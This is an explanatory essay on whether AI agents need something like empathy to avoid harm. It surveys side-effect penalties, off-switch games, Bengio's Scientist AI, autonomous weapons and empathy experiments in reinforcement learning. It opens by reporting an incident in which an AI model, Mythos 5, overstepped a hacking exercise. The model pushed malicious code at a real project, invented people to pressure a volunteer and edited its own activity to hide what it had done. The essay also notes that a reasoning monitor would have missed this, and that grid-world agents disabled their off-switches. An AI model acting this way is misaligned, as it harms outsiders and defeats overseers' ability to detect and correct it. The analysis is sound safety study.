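The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of these runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press a real volunteer to accept the code. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

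The agent had chosen the wrong project. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report, described by Willison (2026), it appeared to believe mistakenly that the project was related to its task. Yet it paid close attention to what the people involved would think. In its summarised reasoning, it planned how to make a comment from one of its invented people look independent. To deceive people, it reasoned about their beliefs, as the SimpleToM questions require.

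It is unclear whether the agent knew that they were people. AISI calls the evidence mixed and says it cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Someone playing a computer game can predict exactly how a guard will react to a lie without believing that the lie wrongs anyone. If the agent took the volunteer for a character in the exercise, it was mistaken about the facts, and its skill at predicting his reaction would not have corrected that mistake. If it knew that he was real, it failed to weigh the effect on him properly or to care about it.

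The design of the exercise contributed to what happened. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because in other runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it.

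### How far to trust the written reasoning

A chain of thought is better evidence of what a model can foresee than of why it acted. When Mythos 5 wrote that uploading the program would be a real attack if the internet were real, it showed that it could predict that consequence, but not how much the prediction influenced its choice. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a model may use information that it never mentions. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

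Asking a model afterwards does not settle whether it foresaw the harm. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Researchers have also changed how often a model chooses blackmail by adjusting its internal representations of emotions, so its written reasons may not include everything that affects its choice.

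Relying on written reasoning can also let harm go undetected. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to classify its actions as causing no real harm. Anthropic's reruns are more informative than the text alone because they changed what the model was shown and recorded what it did next.

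Believing that a situation is a test also affects models differently depending on the scenario. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail less often when it wrote that it was in a test, but Mythos 5 justified an attack by assuming it was in a simulation. This is probably because a staged office suggests that somebody is checking the model's conduct, while in a hacking exercise the model's job is to attack.

### Which cases become public

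Published incidents are a poor guide to how often each ability fails. The July 2026 incidents all came from tests in which companies or governments had asked models to hack something, and the models usually lacked the safeguards that ordinary users' versions have. After finding a fourth incident that its first review had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what caused the worst ones.

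The victims in these reports were also mostly organisations, so they are a weak test of whether an agent can judge grief or fear. The reports seldom include agents that foresaw a harm and held back, because holding back rarely leads to an investigation. The agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face is known only because METR was already reading the transcripts of agents that had used the same message board.

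## Can a system with no affect avoid doing harm?

The clinic could try to stop its agent from sending the letter without giving the agent anything like grief. Researchers have proposed penalising a system for changing more than its task requires, making it ask when it is unsure what people want, and having a separate program check its actions. None of these methods requires the system to feel anything, but someone has to supply the information that a person's feelings might otherwise have provided.

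### Penalties for side effects

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. Nothing in the robot's reward counts against breaking it. The designers could forbid breaking vases, but then they would have to think of everything else in the room that might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty for disturbing the surroundings:

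total reward = task reward − β × deviation from a baseline

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. A robot asked to make an omelette has to break eggs, and it still will if the omelette earns enough to outweigh the penalty. Going round the vase only costs a little time, so there the penalty decides the matter.

Their measure of deviation, *relative reachability*, is roughly the share of the room's possible states that the robot has put out of reach. Breaking one of two vases puts half of those states out of reach, and breaking both puts three-quarters out of reach. A cruder measure depends only on whether the robot can still restore the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so a robot that had broken one would have no reason to spare the rest.

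A robot can also behave badly if it measures its effects against the wrong baseline. In one test environment, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. A robot that compares the room with how it started takes the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. In another, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If it compares the room with how it would be if the robot had never acted, it collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, though they don't claim to have found every bad incentive.

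Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, generalise this method. They give the robot some spare goals that are not part of its task, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − Q*ᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

Here Q*ᵢ*(*s*, *a*) estimates how much the robot could eventually earn on spare goal *i* if it took action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot then maximises:

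R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

R is the task reward, and Scale is the total of the spare-goal values if the robot does nothing. λ works as it does in the clinic formula, except that it multiplies disruption instead of harm.

To put invented numbers on the vase, say that the robot earns 1 for driving straight through it and 0.9 for the slower route round it. The robot also has three spare goals, with these values:

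| Spare goal | Do nothing | Drive through the vase | Steer round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the vase whole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep the floor clear | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Get to the charger | 10 | 10 | 9.4 |

Driving through the vase changes these values by 16 in total, and steering round it changes them by 0.6. With a scale of 30 and λ at 0.67, Turner and colleagues' default, driving through scores 1 − 0.67 × 16/30, or about 0.64, and steering round scores 0.9 − 0.67 × 0.6/30, or about 0.89. The robot therefore steers round the vase, but it would drive through if λ were zero.

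The spare goals don't have to include one about the vase, as they do in this example. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random and found that as few as five were enough. Breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals usually protects what its designers care about too.

The method was tested in five small grid worlds. An ordinary learning agent got a crate stuck in a corner, bumped into a person pacing up and down, and disabled its own off-switch. The full version of the new agent did none of these things and also passed the two tests with conveyor belts. A simpler version that could not plan ahead still disabled the switch. The method discourages disabling the switch because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off gains a great deal of ability. The vulnerable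 agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose might instead tend to resist being switched off.

In the test with the pacing person, contact removes the person from the grid, which affects many of the spare goals. The agent therefore avoids people for the same reason it avoids vases. It has no such reason when an action hurts someone but changes little else. Suppose an office agent copies a whole department into an email telling a woman that her colleagues find her stupid. A mail server stores a few more kilobytes, and the agent can still do everything it could do before. If its spare goals concern files and calendars, the penalty is close to zero. Moving ten thousand old documents to another folder would probably bring a larger penalty. For the same reason, the penalty would not stop the clinic's letter to the parents.

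Designers could add a spare goal that depends on how the woman feels, or on whether the parents would trust the clinic again. Turner and colleagues point out that an agent with a learned estimate for such a goal becomes sensitive to anything relevant to it. But the designers would have to decide in advance that feelings such as humiliation matter and give the agent a way to predict them, whereas they can protect the vase without ever having thought about vases.

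Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty, even when an agent leaves a desperate message unanswered. The penalty's strength is hard to set, because a weak penalty allows damage and a strong one stops the agent from working at all. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust this strength, λ, while the system runs, with long-run guarantees on how often undesirable outcomes occur, though someone presumably still has to define those outcomes.

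### Asking somebody who knows

An agent that knows it may be wrong about what people value has a reason to ask them. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues formalised this idea in 2016 as what is now called an *assistance game*. In the version in *AssistanceZero* (2025), a human and an assistant act in the same environment to maximise a shared reward. The human knows what the reward depends on, and the assistant must infer it from the human's actions. Russell built a general proposal for safe AI on this idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), arguing that a machine should aim to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are.

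*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes a simple case in which a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide. The paper proves that a robot that is unsure what the person wants has an incentive to let her decide, if she is somewhat rational. She will stop the robot when the action would be bad and let it go ahead otherwise, so the robot expects to do better by her standards than if it decided alone.

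Suppose the clinic's agent thinks a particular notice has a 95 per cent chance of doing 40 units of good, counting everyone's interests, and a 5 per cent chance of doing 500 units of harm. Sending it does 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 500 = 13 units of good on average. If the agent asks the manager first, and she always answers correctly, the notice goes out only when it will do good, and the average rises to 38. Even if interrupting her does 5 units of harm, asking is worth 33. The agent can work this out without knowing what grief is like, or even which kind of harm the notice might do.

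But the agent does need to have the doubt. If it put the chance of harm at zero, sending would be worth 40 and asking 35, so it would send the letter. An agent that never connects a date of death with a final notice has no particular reason to doubt this account, so the problem of noticing what matters remains. The designers could make it doubt any account that looks unusual, which would probably flag the parents' account along with many harmless ones.

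The person's answer also has to be informative. If the manager approves everything without reading it, asking is worth 13 − 5 = 8, and the agent does better by not asking. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the general point that a robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

A subtler problem arises when the agent and the manager know different things. The agent may have the date of death on file while the manager sees only the amount owed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an AI always has an incentive to defer to a person who knows everything it knows, and has none if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, the paper gives cases in which telling the person more makes the AI defer less.

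The agent also has to learn from the right people. The manager wants the money and the parents want to be left alone, but the agent can only ask the manager. If she doesn't care how the parents feel, an agent that learns faithfully from her will learn to disregard their feelings too. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people whose interests may differ widely. It shows that impossibility theorems about voting apply here too, and that people may misrepresent what they want to influence the robot. It also examines whether people are less tempted to do this when they have to show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up. But the parents can't show the agent their preferences if they don't know it exists.

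Some critics doubt the framework itself. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistant of this kind assumes some utility function (a single scale for ranking every outcome) describes a person, and is uncertain only about which one. She may have no settled view about how to balance a debt against a family's grief. Turner and colleagues cite work by Ryan Carey showing that the assistant's willingness to accept correction depends on starting with the right set of possible preferences. If nobody included "leave bereaved people alone for a while" in that set, the assistant can't learn it, however long it watches the manager.

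For years, researchers could only test assistance games on toy problems with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* raised that number to about 10⁴⁰⁰. The right goal is now less likely to be missing from the list, though the longer list doesn't give the system any empathy.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal, proposes using a separate system with no goals of its own to check whether an AI's actions are safe. In June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero to build it (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls the system *Scientist AI*. It learns to explain data and estimate probabilities, but does not act. When another AI proposes an action, Scientist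 AI works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them, and rejects the action if that probability is above a threshold.

Considering several interpretations partly answers Véliz's point that a robot told not to make people cry won't vaccinate children. A predictor that also considered the reading "do not make people suffer overall" would predict that vaccination satisfies it. But under the 2025 rule, an action that fails any plausible reading counts as a violation, so the rule might still block vaccination. The clinic has the same problem if its rule is "do not cause distress", because most final notices cause some.

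A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave a more exact rule, which compares acting with holding back:

increase in risk = ln[*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability of the harm if the system releases the output, and *p*₀ is the probability if the system withholds it. The system withholds the output if the increase in log-odds from *p*₀ to *p*₁ reaches a set threshold. Suppose the clinic defines the harm as severe and needless distress, and sets the threshold at 1. For an ordinary debtor, the notice raises the probability of that harm from 1 to 2 per cent, a log-odds increase of 0.7, so the system sends the notice. For the bereaved parents, the probability rises from 1 to 60 per cent, a log-odds increase of 5, so the system blocks the notice. A separate threshold limits the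 risk from everything the system releases over time, which matters for harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependency.

The predictor in this design predicts what will happen and how people will feel, but doesn't care about either. People decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, and ordinary code holds back the letter. The system therefore refrains from an act because of how it would affect people, although no part of the system has affect. As with the clinic's manual, the people who wrote the definition of harm probably drew on their own feelings, but they could write it once for a million letters.

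Scientist AI's training is also meant to make it distinguish "somebody wrote X" from "X is true". Anthropic's monitoring system lacked this safeguard and would have accepted Mythos 5's claim that its target was simulated. A predictor that worked as Bengio intends would treat that claim as something the agent had written, and estimate from all the evidence whether the target was real.

A very capable predictor might still become an agent. It affects the world through the people who read its answers, and if developers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, it could learn to make the world more predictable. Some predictions also make themselves true. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank, while a forecast that it will survive can calm its customers. Either forecast would come true, so the one the predictor gave would in effect determine the outcome. Bengio and colleagues respond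 that the predictor should learn only from a fixed set of data, so that nothing in training rewards it for the effects of its answers. Where several predictions would make themselves true, separate code selects one using explicit rules that people can audit.

The 2026 paper turns this response into a theorem. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the blocking rule in place, would raise the risk of the chosen harm too much. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors, before training, among predictors of about equal accuracy, and C is the most that training could multiply that fraction by. To use invented numbers, if one in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that fraction by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny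 because doing serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training does not reward such answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes this as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

The theorem applies to a predictor that systematically misleads people, not one that makes errors because it lacks data, so it would not cover an error like Gemini CLI's about the folder. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they have not yet provided a finished method. The rule assumes that not acting is safe, which is true of sending a billing letter but not of dispatching an ambulance.

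The paper leaves people to define harm, and concedes that a definition that could withstand determined optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. It does not claim that the predictor will arrive at moral truth. If the clinic defines harm as injury or financial loss, even a perfect predictor will let the letter through.

The approach also faces practical objections. When he launched LawZero, Bengio said the checking system must be at least as smart as the agent it checks (TRT World, *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). That would make it expensive. He also told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons". The paper *AI Safety* (September 2026) treats Scientist AI as one component among several and adds independent verification and operational controls, so that one mistaken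 prediction would not by itself let a harmful action through.

There is some evidence that a separate check helps, even without the full design. The reviewing model that Tang and colleagues added to their agents prevented many risky actions, though far from all. It had no goal of its own in the task and needed no feelings about the outcome.

### Weapons without anger or compassion

Governments have argued over a version of this question about weapons for more than a decade. A *lethal autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

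The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that armed robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes shoot too soon out of fear or take revenge out of anger. A robot can be built without these emotions, and because it has no life to protect, it can hold fire until a target is confirmed as hostile. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them.

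Arkin and a colleague also designed a component with a simple form of functional affect. It had a variable for guilt, which rose when an attack did more damage than the robot had predicted. As the variable rose, the robot lost the use of more of its weapons.

Human Rights Watch took the opposite view in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*. In one example, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A soldier can identify with her fear and see that the family is harmless, but a machine might register one person running at it and two with weapons.

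This example is about reading intentions, and the failure it describes is a mistaken prediction. In 2012 it was reasonable to expect a machine to fail this way. A current language model would very likely understand a written description of the scene, but a weapon has to work from blurred images in a few seconds, with people around it who are trying to deceive it. Tests would have to show whether a machine can do that. The soldier's own fear might help him recognise the mother's, or it might make him fire.

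Human Rights Watch's argument about compassion is harder to answer with better software. Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law would let them kill, and troops have refused orders to fire on crowds. A dictator with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about such refusals. Engineers could program a machine to show restraint, but the dictator would choose the program. This is a danger even if the machine foresees every death correctly. Arkin could reply that a machine won't massacre a village to avenge dead comrades. It is hard to say which effect is larger, because investigators can count massacres but have little evidence of the times soldiers chose not to fire.

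Other objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on emotion. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that people have difficulty predicting and limiting what these weapons will do, which makes the rules hard to follow. Keeping a person involved may not be enough. Campaigners quoted in Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warn that operators can come to approve a computer's recommendations automatically.

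The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. It has 128 member states and already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for rules on autonomous weapons but did not settle whether the rules would be binding. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

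The conference in Geneva ended on 21 November without binding rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted such rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), and the treaty's members decide by consensus. The members agreed that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. Under those terms, an autonomous weapon that felt compassion would still be banned if nobody could predict what it would do.

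## Does building empathy into artificial agents make them safer?

A separate checking program has to catch each harmful plan an agent produces. Some researchers would rather build an agent that produces fewer harmful plans because it counts harm to others against a plan from the start. Several have tried this by giving artificial agents something like empathy, so far mostly in small simulations. Others have proposed it for machines far more intelligent than people.

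### Maternal instincts and hardwired drives

Geoffrey Hinton expects AI systems to seek more control, Rogelberg reported from the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 (*‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, 2025). Hinton told the conference that attempts to keep people dominant would fail, because the machines would be much smarter and would find ways round the safeguards (Thubron, *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*). The only case he could think of where a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother. He therefore wants developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, so that it will "really care about people".

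Hinton repeated the proposal in Toronto in 2026. According to BetaKit, he said that developers must make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", and that only such AIs would protect people from rogue ones. He called the idea "the best I can do here, so far".

In response to the 2025 speech, Yann LeCun said Hinton was proposing a simplified version of what LeCun had been saying for years. According to Thubron, LeCun wants engineers to hardwire AI so that it can act only to achieve goals people set, and only within guardrails. The two guardrails he considers most important are submission to humans and empathy. He would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over, and compares them all to animals' instincts and drives.

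Hinton and LeCun are asking for empathy, not for a machine that is better at foreseeing harm. Hinton complains that companies work on making AI more intelligent and neglect its empathy. LeCun's design puts prediction and concern in different parts of the machine. The slides for a talk by LeCun (2022) show a "world model" that predicts future states, a cost module that computes "discomfort", and an actor that looks for the best sequence of actions. In the clinic formula, the world model would supply P, and empathy would affect how much the predicted harm counts.

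The two proposals differ more than LeCun's reply suggests. LeCun wants AI to submit to humans, which Hinton thinks will not last. A mother who cares about her baby doesn't obey it, and she will take scissors away from it even if it screams. AI researcher Fei-Fei Li called Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it", as zhangxinyue (2025) reports, and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection is hard to dismiss, because an AI that treated adults as babies could care about them deeply and still make most of their decisions for them.

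Other critics doubt that there is an instinct to copy. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* says that Hinton's plan assumes a maternal instinct exists, and notes that Hinton himself mentioned the social pressure on mothers to look after their children. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's point that human maternal instincts involve chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms. Like Stewart's argument about the central nervous system, Thagard's point rules out a machine with a human mother's instinct, but not a machine that protects people for some other reason. According to ABC 17 News, Hinton concedes that he does not know how engineers could do it.

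LeCun offers more of a design, but somebody still has to write the part of the cost module that registers discomfort when a person suffers. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a forum post about his architecture, discusses a further difficulty. The planner searches for actions that it predicts will cause the machine little discomfort, so if the machine wrongly rates some strange situation as comfortable, the search will tend to find it. For example, an AI that felt discomfort when people cried might sedate them to prevent the crying.

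A third proposal, made by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio in 2019, is to build machines that must keep their internal state within safe limits to survive, as living bodies do through *homeostasis*. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, describes their view that such machines would gain a kind of vulnerability and might come to respond with empathy. The vulnerable agents that Christov-Moore and colleagues propose belong to the same line of work. Man and Naoto Yoshida have since tested under what conditions such machines look after one another.

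### Two agents and one supply of food

Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* starts from experiments in which one capuchin monkey shared food with another through a mesh. In their simplest simulation, one agent, the *possessor*, has food, and the other, the *partner*, has none. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy falls to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays Low until the agent eats. At every step the possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the partner's energy to High. The partner cannot act. The run ends when either agent has stayed Low for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps.

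The possessor learns by reinforcement learning. It has a *drive*, D, which measures how far it is from the state it should be in, and it earns a reward whenever D falls:

D = −ln P*(energy)

Yoshida and Man set P*, the desirability of each state, at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 0.05 when the possessor is High and about 3.00 when it is Low.

They compared four conditions, training 20 agents from scratch in each. In two of them, they coupled the agents by adding the partner's drive to the possessor's own:

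D = D_possessor + w × D_partner

The weight w was 0.5.

| Condition | Sees the partner's energy? | Coupled to the partner? | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed food, and runs stayed short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Passed food mainly when the partner was Low |

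A single step explains the pattern. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor eats the food, it will certainly be High at the next step. If it passes the food, it has a 0.1 chance of becoming Low, so its own expected drive is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00, or about 0.35.

| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive | Total without coupling | Total with coupling |
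|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| Pass | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The uncoupled possessor eats because eating gives it a total of 0.05, which is less than the 0.35 from passing the food. It eats whether or not it can see that its partner is starving, since its total doesn't include the partner's 3.00. The coupled possessor passes the food because passing gives 0.37 and eating gives 1.55, and any w above 0.1 would be enough for it to pass in this situation. If both agents are Low, however, it feeds itself first, because eating gives 1.55 and passing gives 3.02.

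Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two larger settings. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-square track and carry it to the partner at the other. In the other, both agents moved around an open field, where an occasional accident left one of them unable to move until the other fed it. Agents again helped their partners only with coupling. In one recorded example, an agent brought food back to its immobilised partner.

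### What the sharing depended on

In the food-sharing game, the uncoupled possessor never had a reason to help. Yoshida and Man show that eating is always best for the possessor alone, whatever the risk of losing energy. Even the partner's starvation, which ends the run, doesn't reduce a well-fed possessor's reward, because it earns reward only when its drive falls and its drive is already as low as it can go. Uncoupled possessors were therefore almost certain not to learn to share. The open field was a fairer test because an agent there could later need its partner to feed it, but uncoupled agents still did not learn to help. The results clearly show that information about another's need does not supply a motive to help, but they don't show that affective empathy is the only motive that would work. If Yoshida and Man had rewarded the possessor for feeding a Low partner, seeing the partner's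 energy would have been enough for it to learn to share.

The coupling is a term in a reward, and its presence is not evidence that the agent feels anything. This term, rather than the possessor's own vulnerability, made the possessor share food. The possessor's own drive kept it alive, since an agent with only the partner's drive would pass food at every step and eventually starve. A defender of affect could answer that the coupled drive is functional affect, since it gets worse when the partner suffers and steers what the possessor does. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it would also cover almost any reward that depends on how somebody else fares, including one that engineers wrote with no thought of emotion.

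In these first experiments, the computer told the possessor exactly how its partner was doing. Yoshida and Man then made it work this out from the partner's "expression", a set of five numbers that an agent's energy produced automatically. The possessor learned to read its own expressions, by comparing them with its own energy, and then applied the same decoder to the partner's. They measured how long both agents survived on the track, with a 95 per cent confidence interval:

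| Coupled? | Also observes the partner's decoded state? | Decoder trained? | Average survival, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 342 ± 36 |
| Yes | No | No | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,147 ± 558 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,182 ± 791 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,812 ± 368 |

Agents that cared about their partner but had an untrained decoder, which read the partner's expressions more or less arbitrarily, did much better than agents that could read their partner but did not care. This surprised Yoshida and Man, who did not see the same effect in the simpler food-sharing game and say it needs more study. Among agents with full empathy, training the decoder still more than doubled the average survival time.

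The decoder worked because both agents expressed their energy levels in exactly the same way, as members of one species roughly do. People and machines do not express their states in the same way. A billing agent that had learned what its own low battery looks like could not use that to understand what it means when a parent stops answering the phone. It would have to learn this from what people say and do, as language models largely have already, and having a body would not obviously help.

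### Concern as a separate setting

In the food-sharing game and on the track, the partner could never repay the possessor, whereas people often help others because they expect something in return. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, studied agents that can repay or punish each other. Two agents repeatedly play the *prisoner's dilemma*. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each agent predicts what the other will do from the history of play, and then scores its options by a weighted average:

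score = (1 − λ) × own expected points + λ × partner's expected points

This λ is very close to the λ in the clinic formula. Albarracin and colleagues set it by hand and do not claim that the agents share each other's feelings. Because λ represents only how much the partner's results matter to the agent, these agents have something like compassion without affective empathy.

With λ at zero, the agents mostly defected, and learning more about the partner's character did little to change this. When λ was high enough in both agents, they kept cooperating. Better prediction helped a little near the point where cooperation began. Planning further ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that repaid each move in kind, but slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

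When one agent cared more than its partner, the partner systematically exploited it. Suppose an agent with λ at 0.5 is sure that its partner will defect. If it cooperates, it gets 0 and the partner gets 5, for a score of 2.5. If it defects, each gets 1, for a score of 1. It therefore cooperates, even though it has correctly predicted the betrayal. Any λ above 0.2 is enough to make an agent cooperate when it is sure its partner will defect, but λ must be above 0.4 when it is sure its partner will cooperate. The threshold is lower with a defector because the agent gives up less by cooperating and the partner gains more.

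A billing agent with unconditional concern for debtors would have the same problem with a man who lied about a child's death. To fix this, its designers would have to give it some way to check the story, or make its concern depend on how the other party behaves, because improving the concern itself would not help. Engineers could also use the same formula to build a spiteful agent, by putting a negative weight on the partner's points.

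### Swapping places with a cat

The agents described so far received their partner's drive or points as a number that meant the same thing for both agents. A robot among people and animals must instead estimate how much an action would hurt them. In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) had a robot make this estimate by imagining itself in the other's place, as Goldman thinks people do.

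Their robot shares a small grid with a cat that wanders at random. The robot earns 1 point for every step it stays in working order, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The run ends if the robot is harmed, while a harmed cat leaves the grid. Nothing in the robot's reward protects the cat, and getting rid of the cat removes the only danger to the robot.

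From its own collisions, the robot learns a value function that rates dangerous positions as bad. Bussmann and colleagues' program then constructs an imaginary scene in which the robot and the cat have changed places, and asks the same value function how good that scene would be for the robot. The robot learns to choose actions by a mixture of the two:

value = selfishness × value in its own place + (1 − selfishness) × value in the cat's place

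A robot with a selfishness of 1 is an ordinary learning agent. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and were worse at surviving, since the cat was still around to run into them, but they eventually learned to stay in working order without hurting it. Bussmann and colleagues ran each version five times.

In a second test, a robot and a person collect nine batteries. The first battery each collects is worth 1.0 to them, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot that already has four would gain 0.6 from the next one, whereas a person with none would gain 1.0, so a robot that weighs both gains equally has a reason to leave it for the person. The two shared the batteries' value most equally when the robot's selfishness was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

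An ordinary agent with a penalty of 100 points for harming the cat also learned to avoid it. With swapping places, nobody has to think of the cat beforehand, as long as the robot has learned that collisions are bad for itself. This makes the method more selective than the general penalties for side effects in the previous section, which treat a vase and a person alike. However, hand-written code located the cat, even when the robot could not see it, and produced the imaginary scene, so the robot did not learn to take the cat's point of view.

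Swapping places also fails when the other party wants different things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which a cat would not enjoy. Overlooking distress is a more worrying error. Because the clinic's agent has never had a child to lose, it would see no reason to be upset if it imagined receiving its own final notice, only an email asking for 400 dollars.

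*Towards Empathetic Planning* gives the example of Alice, who has agoraphobia and walks to work because a crowded bus might bring on a panic attack. A planner that modelled itself in her place but kept its own standards would send her by bus, the fastest option. A planner that represents her fear and her beliefs might suggest a bus on a similar route that is empty, though Alice wrongly believes it is always crowded. Knowing what Alice fears would be just as useful to somebody who wanted to keep her at home. The paper lists benevolence and a refusal to manipulate as further requirements for an empathetic planner.

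Later methods try to learn what the other agent values. *EMOTE* (2023) learns to translate another agent's situation into an equivalent one for the learner. If the other agent pursues its own kind of pellet, the translation shows that pellet as the learner's kind, and shows anything the other agent ignores as bare floor. The translation relies on similarities in how the two agents behave, so it can be wrong. In one game it sometimes treated a button as a pellet because the button stood in front of a door the other agent was heading for.

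Alamdari and colleagues' *Be Considerate* (2021) replaces the imagined swap with an addition to the agent's reward, an estimate of how well others will be able to do by their own standards after the agent has acted. An adjustable weight on this estimate makes the agent more self-centred or more selfless. The calculation does not refer to the agent's own experience. It does require a good estimate of what other people want, which brings back the problem of predicting feelings, and the designer must choose to give that estimate some weight.

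### Using the same circuits for self and others

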